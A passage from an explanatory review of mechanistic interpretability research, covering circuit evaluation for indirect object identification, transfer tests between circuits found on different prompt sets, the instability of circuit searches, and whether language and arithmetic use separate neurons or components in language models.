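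All of these tests reward a circuit for matching the model where the model is right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits also explain the model's errors. The model chose the wrong name on 640 of the paper's 60,000 indirect object prompts, or about 1 percent. A circuit could miss all of these errors with almost no effect on its average score.

### The same algorithm in other models

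The results so far concern one model at the end of its training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. For each model at each point, they searched automatically for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

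In models of different sizes, name movers appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, when the models learned the task or just before. Later in training, individual heads sometimes lost their roles and other heads took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar in small and large models, although larger models used more components. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a circuit found in a small, fully trained model can be informative about larger models and longer training.

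Their evidence concerns types of head, which they identified partly with measures developed for other models. At that level, Pythia differs clearly from GPT-2 small in one way. GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the score of the right name, but the corresponding heads in Pythia lower the score of the wrong name, which helps the model answer correctly. Sun and Toneva compared activations, as described in the previous section, and found a low average similarity between GPT-2 and Pythia models on this task. Both findings can be true, since two models may use the same types of head and still represent the information differently.

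More recent work supports a partial similarity across model families. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extracted a small set of task-related directions from each of six models, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. It measured how closely activity along those directions correlated between models from prompt to prompt, after removing differences due to the task's variables and the template. The strongest correlation averaged 0.65 across pairs of models, compared with 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled. So the models share more than the right answers, but much of the variation is specific to each model.

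### A different circuit for each kind of prompt

Wang and colleagues treated the two name orders, ABBA and BABA, as one task and averaged over them. Miller and colleagues' scores suggested that the orders differ. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found another hint of this when it analyzed GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoder features instead of heads. Its circuits closely matched the published one, including the same two main induction heads, but differed subtly between ABBA and BABA prompts.

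In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) have since confirmed the difference by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method needs only one normal run of the model. It starts from a head that affects the answer and traces why that head attended to a particular word.

1. Split the information the head received into the contributions of earlier components, each along a particular direction. Franco and colleagues call such a contribution a signal.
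2. Rank the signals by how much they raise the head's attention to the word.
3. Subtract them from the top down, in a calculation, until the attention falls below a threshold. The subtracted signals become connections in the circuit.
4. Repeat the process for the earlier heads that sent those signals.

The resulting circuits formed distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. Heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different mechanisms for identifying the right name. They also gave models the task in four languages. The same components were often active in each language, but the signals between them were often specific to one language, and more closely related languages had more similar circuits.

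Whether GPT-2 small has one indirect object circuit therefore depends partly on whether researchers list heads or signals. The set of heads is much the same for many prompts, but the signals fall into several families. The method explains only why heads attend where they do, and an automated check found reliable short descriptions for only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31 percent in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The next section covers the separate test of whether a circuit found on one variant of a task works on another.

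### What the circuit still explains

The central account has held up in later studies with features, per-prompt tracing and other models, which also found heads that detect the repeated name and heads that copy the remaining one. The account also led to a correct prediction about new inputs. If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues put an extra sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence about the gift, so that each prompt contained both names twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra sentence about John instead of Mary lowered the error rate to 0.4 percent, so the added length wasn't the cause.

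Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing about the circuit. They also did not fully understand how the heads behave on these prompts, since the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well.

The circuit is a good account of which heads usually carry the right name to the output when a prompt follows one of these templates, but the tests it failed measured something else.

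| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Search for damaging sets of heads | Does the circuit still behave like the model after any kind of damage? |
| Other ablation methods | Does the circuit also work without the information that all the prompts share, or with values from a single unrelated prompt? |
| Worst case of a million pairs | Does the circuit reproduce the model's full prediction on every prompt? |
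| Equivalence | Is the circuit as likely to outscore the model as to fall short of it? |
| Independence | Is everything relevant to the task inside the circuit? |
| Minimality of connections | Does the circuit need every one of its connections when nothing else is missing? |

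## When two circuits are two mechanisms

When a search finds one circuit on some prompts and a different circuit on others, the model may be using two mechanisms, or the search may have picked out different parts of the same one. Researchers can check by running the circuit found on the first set of prompts on the second set, and comparing its score with that of the circuit found there. If the first circuit does about as well, the differences between the two probably don't matter. No one has run this transfer test on Franco and colleagues' families of per-prompt circuits, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out.

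Two studies from 2026 ran transfer tests, and their results seem to conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports different circuits that carry out the same computation. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports single circuits that combine several computations.

### Copying rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should predict the target word next. In a shorter version, the prompt would be "river lamp stone cloud tall green river lamp stone" and the answer would be "cloud". The task doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it works with both rare and common ones.

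The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training text and matched the bands for word length. Each band was one condition, and a fifth condition drew on all four bands in proportion to natural frequency. For each condition, they searched for circuits in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran each search three times with new words, which gave 75 circuits in total.

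The search method, ACDC, starts with every connection between components and tests them one at a time. It replaces the connection's value with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones, and removes the connection if the model's predictions hardly change. The remaining connections are the circuit. On average, the circuit contained 31 percent of the connections in the smallest model and 3 percent in the largest.

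| Pythia model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the 1.4B model, circuits from different conditions differed only slightly more than circuits from two searches in the same condition, and on average they worked nearly as well on the other conditions as on their own. The overlap between conditions is therefore not enough to show that the model copies rare and common words differently.

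The researchers also took connections that appeared in only one condition and added them to the connections common to all five. Specialised connections should help mainly in their own condition, but accuracy in the other conditions rose 81 to 97 percent as much as it did in the condition the connections came from.

The connections common to all five conditions achieved only 71 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14 percent in the largest. Including every connection that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap in all models above 70 million parameters. Interchangeable routes would explain this. Suppose a model has three routes that do the same job, and each search keeps two of them at random. A given route has a 13 percent chance of appearing in all five conditions but a 79 percent chance of appearing in at least three.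 Keeping only the connections common to all five therefore excludes most of the routes, even though each circuit contains enough of them to do the job.

### Scoring components or connections

These figures depend on a detail of scoring that many circuit studies leave implicit. Suppose a model has four components, where A sends its output to B, C and D, and B and C each send theirs to D, which produces the answer. A search selects two of the five connections, A→B and B→D.

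Edge-level scoring keeps only the two selected connections and replaces what the other three carry. Source-level scoring keeps everything sent by any component with at least one selected connection. A and B both qualify, so it keeps four connections.

| Connection | Selected by the search | Edge-level scoring | Source-level scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| B→D | Yes | Kept | Kept |
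| A→D | No | Replaced | Kept |
| A→C | No | Replaced | Kept |
| C→D | No | Replaced | Replaced |

Suppose each intact connection into D adds one point to the right answer, which needs two points to win. At edge level, only B→D is intact, so the circuit fails. At source level, A→D is also intact, so the same circuit succeeds using a connection that the search had rejected.

The Darmstadt researchers measured this inflation on the strict core. Its accuracy was 22 percentage points higher at source level than at edge level in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where edge-level accuracy was about 12 percent. A researcher using source-level scoring would have thought this core was nearly complete. The 85-point gap is extreme because the strict core leaves out so many useful connections, but source-level scoring has the same weakness in any comparison of circuits that share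 components and differ in their connections.

### A control with two known mechanisms

A transfer test is evidence of a shared mechanism only if it can fail. To find out whether theirs could, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first word of each prompt was a cue for which rule to use. Under one rule, the model had to find the earlier occurrence of the last word and copy what came after it; under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could therefore have different answers.

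Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised table, and removing the MLP blocks from those layers did the reverse. So before they searched for any circuits, the researchers knew that the rules used different components in those six models.

In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and their accuracy fell from 99.9 percent to 57.7 percent when tested on the other rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when one depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms inside a pretrained model could be much harder to separate.

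### What the copying result leaves open

ACDC keeps or removes a connection at every word position at once. If rare words use a connection at one position and common words use it at another, both circuits will include it and the transfer test will miss the difference. The test also can't detect differences between features inside a component. Differences in accuracy are less of a worry, because the test could reliably detect an advantage as small as 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

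Connections found in only one condition helped slightly more there, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros, so they attribute it to how they had corrupted the prompts. But using zeros also reduced the models with 410 million or more parameters to near-chance accuracy, so any advantage in those models would have been hard to detect.

They also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt with rare words into one with common words, and vice versa. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied stream at least 94 percent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This test doesn't depend on any circuit, but it worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the stream may already contain the answer, so it gives little evidence about how the model computed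 that answer.

The models typically settled on common words after 61 to 72 percent of their layers and on rare words after 78 to 90 percent. The researchers could not explain why rare words took longer.

A smaller experiment on choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun gave similar results. Circuits differed between bands but transferred well, and connections found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Circuits had a significant advantage in their own condition in only one of the five models, where it was 1.9 points.

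### Why a search returns one circuit

The copying study began with one procedure and found many circuits. Rai and colleagues examined the opposite case, in which prompts need different mechanisms and the search returns one circuit anyway. Most automatic methods make this unavoidable. They give every connection e a score on each prompt x, equal to the change in the output when a corrupted value replaces what the connection carries. Since exact scores are slow to compute, a common method called edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates them as

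s(e, x) ≈ (corrupted activation − normal activation) × gradient

where the gradient is how fast the output changes as the activation changes. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. The method then averages each connection's scores over all n prompts,

s(e) = (s(e, x₁) + … + s(e, xₙ)) / n

and keeps the connections with the highest averages.

Suppose a model uses only connections 1 and 2 for sums and only connections 3 and 4 for another task, and each connection scores 1 on the task that uses it and 0 on the other. In an equal mixture of prompts, all four connections average 0.5. A search that keeps four connections will return both pairs as one circuit, and this circuit will pass a faithfulness test on either task. If sums make up only 5 percent of the prompts, connections 1 and 2 average 0.05, and the search may drop them in favor of connections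 that matter a little on every prompt. The averaged scores don't show which prompts used which connections.

Rai and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks, addition and entity binding. Entity binding means keeping track of which item belongs where. The model might be told that a medicine is in one box and a rose is in another, then asked what is in the first. They ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts from each task and on 600 prompts divided equally between the two, and kept the top 5 percent of connections each time.

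| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit worked well on the other task, but the mixed circuit did at least as well as both single-task circuits. It shared 15 percent of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55 percent with only the entity-binding circuit, 28 percent with both, and 2 percent with neither. The mixed circuit seems to be two circuits that share some parts. A researcher who had only the mixed circuit and its high scores could easily have described it as one mechanism.

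EAP-IG found circuits with at least moderate faithfulness on both tasks for all ten task mixtures that Rai and colleagues tested across three models. The simpler EAP method was less consistent. For one of these mixtures, addition and entity binding, its circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. A circuit found on a mixed dataset can therefore miss one of the mechanisms, which scoring each task separately would reveal.

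### Variants of a single task

We would expect addition and entity binding to use different mechanisms, but it is harder to tell whether all the prompts for one task share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the type of name but not the relation between question and answer. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scored below the variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

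| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

These 136 pairs come from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. About three-quarters of them concern entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task.

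Sequence completion is close to the copying task in the Darmstadt study, and all nine of its pairs transferred both ways, so the two studies have consistent results on copying. The apparent conflict comes from tasks where Rai and colleagues changed more than the frequency of the words.

For the indirect object task, the clearest such change replaced names with labels, so that a prompt might end with "Person X gave a drink to Person". On all three models, the circuits for names and for labels each failed on the other's prompts. The word "Person" comes before every label in the prompt, which may give the model a cue for copying that ordinary names don't.

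In entity binding, Qwen's circuit varied with the position of the requested item. Rai and colleagues listed eight items in boxes and asked about one of them. On questions about the eighth item, the circuit for that position had a faithfulness of 0.93, while the circuit for the first position had 0.27. (Their text presents 0.93 as the first-position circuit's score on questions about the first item, but their full results give 0.80 for that score.) The overlap between circuits fell gradually, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. This looks more like one computation that shifts with position than a switch between two unrelated ones.

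### What a one-way transfer shows

The circuit for the eighth position scored 1.22 on questions about the first item, so this pair counts as a one-way transfer, like 85 others. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. Llama's results on the indirect object task fit inclusion. On prompts where two of three people give something to the third, a circuit found on the ordinary two-person prompts scores 0.57, while the circuit found on the three-person prompts scores 0.98. The three-person circuit also scores 0.98 on the two-person prompts. The three-person prompts probably require an extra step that does no harm on the two-person prompts.

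A one-way transfer can also occur when the mechanism is the same. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on the two rarer bands of words had 92.1 percent accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits found on the more common bands had only 71.7 percent accuracy on the rarer ones. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, this would probably count as a one-way transfer. The Darmstadt researchers instead point out that the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. In their experiment with "is" and "are", circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the transfer advantage reversed direction in four of the five models.

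Size can't explain Rai and colleagues' one-way transfers in the same way, because all their circuits for a given model have the same number of connections. But circuits of equal size can still differ in quality. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts with the name order ABBA scored only 0.59 on those prompts, while the BABA circuit scored 0.85 on its own. The BABA circuit did nearly as well as the ABBA circuit on ABBA prompts, at 0.55, but the ABBA circuit scored only 0.52 on BABA prompts. The search may have found a poor ABBA circuit that does badly on both name orders, which would produce a one-way transfer without a second mechanism.

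Scores above 1, the full model's level, also complicate the scoring rule. Qwen's circuit for the third position scored 1.08 on its own questions, and the circuit for the eighth position scored 0.96 on them. The second score is closer to 1, yet it counts as a failure because it is below 1.08 by more than the noise floor. The third position's circuit scored only 0.39 on questions about the eighth item, against 0.93 for the eighth position's own circuit. The pair is therefore one of the seven that transfer neither way, but only the failure on the eighth position's questions is convincing.

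In all seven pairs, the better of the two borrowed circuits scored at least 81 percent as high as the circuit it replaced. This is much weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than the Darmstadt control, where connections from one rule did nothing for the other.

### How much a circuit varies by chance

Before attributing a failed transfer to a second mechanism, a researcher needs to know how much a circuit would change if she searched again on similar prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They studied three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To measure the effect of the sample, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each. They also paraphrased prompts, varied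 the corruption, and used median scores instead of averages.

Circuit discovery was unstable at every stage. A connection's exact score varied widely from one prompt to the next in GPT-2 small, even within the indirect object task. Fast approximations such as EAP added more noise, and small changes in data or settings then produced very different circuits. No combination of settings tested on the year-completion task in GPT-2 small gave consistently similar circuits.

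The other two studies measured the same effect. In the largest Pythia model, only 21 to 27 percent of connections appeared in all three searches on the same frequency band, compared with 68 to 73 percent in the smallest. Rai and colleagues split one variant's prompts in half and found that the circuits from the two halves overlapped by 0.58, compared with 0.026 expected for random sets of the same size. Between different variants, the median overlap was 0.54 when transfer worked in both directions, 0.55 when it worked in one, and 0.45 when it worked in neither. Most of the structural difference between variants therefore also appears between two samples of one variant.

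Suppose a circuit search scores each connection 1 on prompts where it matters and 0 where it doesn't, then ranks connections by their average score. One connection matters on 50 percent of prompts and another on 52 percent. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.05. If the two scores vary independently, the search will rank the connections in the wrong order almost two times in five. When the cut-off falls between them, which one enters the circuit depends on chance.

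A connection whose score varies this much between prompts might belong to a noisy mechanism or to one that the model uses on only half of the prompts. The average is the same in both cases. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how stable their circuits are. This would expose the variation, but researchers would need to compare individual prompts to explain it.

### Whether the 5 percent limit can cause failures

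Replacing one interchangeable connection with another does not make a transfer fail, since either one works, but a limit on circuit size can, even when the model uses the same mechanism for both variants of a task. Suppose that mechanism has 12 connections and the search may keep only 10. Two of the connections hardly matter on the first variant, so the search drops them. They matter more on the second variant, so the circuit found on the first falls short there.

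A circuit with 100 percent of the connections is the full model, so every transfer succeeds. Rai and colleagues also measured faithfulness at many sizes below that, and on the indirect object task the gaps between variants were uneven at small sizes. All their failure counts use the 5 percent limit.

The choice of search method may matter too. On the Darmstadt researchers' copying task, in models above 70 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits had an accuracy of 15 percent or less, while ACDC's circuits of the same size had 88 percent or more. EAP-IG ranks connections independently, so the ones it keeps may not join up into a working circuit. It needed two to five times as many connections to reach about half of the full model's accuracy. Rai and colleagues' circuits did much better on their own prompts, with a median faithfulness of 0.90, but faithfulness there measures the logit difference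 between two answers, which is easier to preserve than ranking the right word above every other.

Their noise floor doesn't settle the matter because it comes from resampling only the test prompts and leaves out the variation that Méloux and colleagues studied, which arises when the search is rerun on new data. The Darmstadt researchers did check for this variation in the copying task. Circuits from repeated searches worked almost equally well on each other's test prompts, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. A similar check on entity binding, along with tests of larger circuits, would show how many of the 86 one-way transfers remain. It would be surprising if chance alone produced the largest drops, such as the one from 0.93 to 0.27, but not if it produced shortfalls of 6 or 7 points.

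### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose to separate the prompts before averaging their scores. Their method, DCD-Cluster, works as follows.

1. Calculate every connection's score on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 percent of the total score.
3. Compress these long lists of marks to 20 numbers per prompt.
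4. Group prompts with similar numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The method does not use task labels. When Rai and colleagues applied it to mixtures of prompts from different tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from only one task. For GPT-2 small, it formed three groups of sequence completion prompts and four of indirect object prompts. Random groups of the same sizes contained prompts from both tasks, and their circuits worked on both.

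Within a task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, the method separated the two variants, placing 87 to 100 percent of prompts in a group made up mostly of their own variant. Four of these pairs also produced circuits that clearly worked on one variant but not the other, and a fifth showed the same pattern more weakly. Random grouping produced this pattern for two pairs. For the 129 pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

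Rai and colleagues also had to specify how many groups the method should make within a task. Its automatic rule typically produced ten when there were only two or three variants. They describe the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right. Clustering detects differences in which connections matter, and the copying study shows that such differences need not affect the computation. A transfer test on each group's circuit gives the hypothesis some support.

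### Several mechanisms on the same prompt

Grouping prompts can separate mechanisms only if each prompt uses one of them. In some tasks, several seem to contribute to the same answer. Rai and colleagues cite *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024), which found that models recall facts by adding up contributions from several independent mechanisms. They also cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where an earlier study had described one circuit. If all three are active on most prompts in different proportions, that could explain why the circuits change so gradually from one list position to the next.

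Arithmetic is a well-documented example. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so by the usual standard it is one circuit for arithmetic.

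Nikankin and colleagues then examined individual neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for high faithfulness in the layers that produce the answer. But roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so from then on the researchers treated each of the four operations as having its own circuit.

Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Together, a few such rules can identify an answer that no single neuron has calculated. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, a second to every number that ends in 8, and a third to every number from 140 to 160. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, gets all three points.

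Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and report that it explains most of the model's accuracy on arithmetic. They matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The matching criterion was fairly loose, requiring just over 60 percent overlap between the prompts that activate a neuron and those the rule covers.

Rai and colleagues count this result as evidence that a model can use several mechanisms for one task, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the combination of heuristics as the mechanism. Both descriptions fit the same neurons. A transfer test between circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks can't distinguish between them, because a circuit found on one set of sums includes whole MLP blocks, which also contain neurons for rules the model didn't use on those sums.

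## Whether language and arithmetic use separate parts of a model

People often group a model's abilities into broad categories, such as language, arithmetic and logic. Recent studies seem to contradict one another about whether these categories correspond to separate parts of a model, mostly because they divided their models into units of different sizes.

### Why people expect separate parts

The expectation that language and arithmetic use separate parts of a model comes partly from neurology. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, cite a 2005 study in which patients with severe agrammatic aphasia, a loss of grammar after brain damage, could still do arithmetic, including calculations with nested parts. Brain scans also mostly show different regions active for language and arithmetic, although a 2018 experiment found that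 processing a sentence and processing an arithmetic expression of similar structure can affect each other.

Separate benchmark scores for language and arithmetic don't show that a model uses separate parts for them, though they too encourage that expectation. BLiMP tests grammar and GSM-Plus tests school maths problems, but a model could use the same parts for both, just as a student uses the same algebra in physics and maths and gets a separate grade in each.

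In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) suggest that training might separate skills because, if arithmetic and grammar used the same neurons, an adjustment that improved one could damage the other. They did not test this explanation.

### What would count as separation

If two abilities use separate parts, their circuits should overlap very little. Removing an ability's own circuit should also damage it more than removing another ability's circuit does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call the difference the specificity gap. For a task A,

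gap = (drop in accuracy on A without A's circuit) − (average drop in accuracy on A without another task's circuit)

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 20 points on average. The gap between the two drops is 40 points. A gap near zero would mean that addition depends on its own circuit no more than on the others.

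Both measures depend on the size of the units. Suppose a small model completes "2 + 3 =" with "5" and "rain + bow =" with "rainbow". One attention head copies the first item to the last position, and another copies the second. An MLP block with four neurons reads the copies. Neurons 1 and 2 respond only to numbers, and the model adds their values. Neurons 3 and 4 respond only to words, and the model uses their values to look up the compound.

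| Part removed | Can it still add? | Can it still join words? |
|---|---|---|
| Either head | No | No |
| The whole MLP block | No | No |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | No | Yes |
| Neurons 3 and 4 | Yes | No |

Both tasks use both heads, so the Jaccard overlap for heads is 2/2 = 1. They share no neurons, so the overlap for neurons is 0/4 = 0. The correct answer to whether addition and joining words share machinery therefore depends on whether a researcher counts heads or neurons.

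### Components overlap and neurons don't

Li and Subramani found the same reversal in five real models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each prompt, they used EAP-IG to select the top 10 percent of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected on at least half of its prompts.

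When the units were whole components, the circuits for any two tasks in the two Gemma 2 models overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00. Boolean logic and indirect object identification had identical circuits. When the units were neurons, no pair of tasks in any of the five models overlapped by more than 0.19, except the two sets of science questions (0.35 to 0.56), which come from the same benchmark. The specificity gap averaged 0.7 percentage points for components and 29.4 for neurons.

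The highest overlaps are weaker evidence than they seem. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and its circuits had about 24 components each, most of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 must have at least 18 in common, so their overlap can't be lower than 18/26, or 0.69, whatever the tasks are. In the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits included many more attention heads, the average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.49, still far above the 0.05 expected for random sets of that size. With a second scoring method, relevance patching, no model's average was above 0.31.

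Arithmetic also had some components of its own. Li and Subramani removed the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. Removing those specific to addition eliminated 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent of the accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing its specific components harmed the remaining tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

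Neuron circuits have a different weakness in that they vary from prompt to prompt. The figures below are for Gemma 2 2B and include features from sparse autoencoders. They show the gap as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

| Unit | Share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9% | 29.7% |
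| Features | 17% | 28.3% |

For addition, only 4 percent of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit were also in the task's circuit. But removing the task's circuit eliminated the model's accuracy on addition, so this small common set is essential. On indirect object identification, removing the common neurons didn't lower accuracy. Removing the common features had no effect either. Li and Subramani conclude that those features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

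The first version of their paper, from May 2026, covered only components. Its abstract emphasized that circuits are not specific to tasks, and its discussion suggested that smaller units might recover task-specific structure. The newest version tests this idea. It finds that component circuits are consistent within a task but not specific to it, while neuron circuits are specific to a task but vary within it. Features behave much like neurons. A claim about "the circuit" for a task therefore needs to state whether the circuit is made of components, neurons or features.

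None of the six tasks tests grammar, so the paper doesn't directly compare language with arithmetic.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues did include grammar. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains, which they chose to match networks in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 tested reasoning about the physical world and 9 tested reasoning about other people.

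Each task consisted of pairs of slightly different prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Han and colleagues scored every MLP neuron the way EAP scores connections and kept the top 0.1 percent for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9 percent, and two from different domains had 3.0 percent. If each circuit had 2,000 neurons, these overlaps would mean about 457 and 117 neurons in common. To check that the difference was not a coincidence, Han and colleagues used a permutation test:

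1. Calculate the difference between the two averages.
2. Shuffle the domain labels among the 46 tasks and calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times and count how often it gives a difference at least as large as the real one.

The probability of so large a difference with random labels was below 0.0001, for the average and for each model separately.

They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with values from the altered prompts. This lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by an average of 25.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points in other domains. The contrast was sharpest for language neurons, where the replacement lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks in other domains. For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

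In an informal demonstration, one model was asked how heat affects a rubber band. After its language neurons were removed, it made grammatical errors but got the physics right. Removing its physical reasoning neurons instead left its grammar intact but made it get the physics wrong. Neurologists look for a similar pattern in patients.

But two tasks in the same domain still have mostly different important neurons, and accuracy on one task usually holds up when the other's neurons are removed, so a domain doesn't behave like an indivisible module. The contrast between domains also depends on how many neurons are counted as important.

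| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Ratio | Overlap expected for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation is concentrated in the most important neurons, which fits the falling ratio. But the domains are separate only in a relative sense. Tasks from different domains overlap less than more similar tasks do, yet much more than random sets would, by a factor of about 60 at the 0.1 percent level.

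### Whether the tasks presuppose the categories

Han and colleagues grouped the tasks before measuring anything. They describe the groups as well-motivated hypotheses, since nobody has recorded people's brain activity during many of these tasks. They put arithmetic, logic and code in one domain, so the averages can't show whether arithmetic and logic are separate.

A permutation test compares the chosen labels only with random ones, so another sensible set of labels might also pass. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same format, two solved examples and a third for the model to complete. If models have neurons for handling that format, those seven tasks will overlap more even if they require no common understanding of physics.

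Clustering is a better check because it doesn't use the labels. Han and colleagues gave a clustering algorithm only the overlaps between tasks and had it form four groups. They compared these groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The index was 0.78, so the overlaps contain most of the proposed structure. But they chose the number of groups, and no algorithm can find a category that cuts across the tasks it is given.

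They also considered whether the groups merely reflect similar wording. Clustering the prompts by sentence meaning gave an index of only 0.39. In a separate analysis that controlled for sentence meaning, belonging to the same domain still predicted greater neuron overlap. But the effect was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 when they controlled for cruder measures of similarity, so wording may account for a good part of the pattern.

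As another check, they ran the same prompts through GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. The results separated language from everything else but showed hardly any division among the reasoning tasks. This is evidence that the prompts alone don't create the four groups. However, GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a reasoning pair, so the method may have had little to detect.

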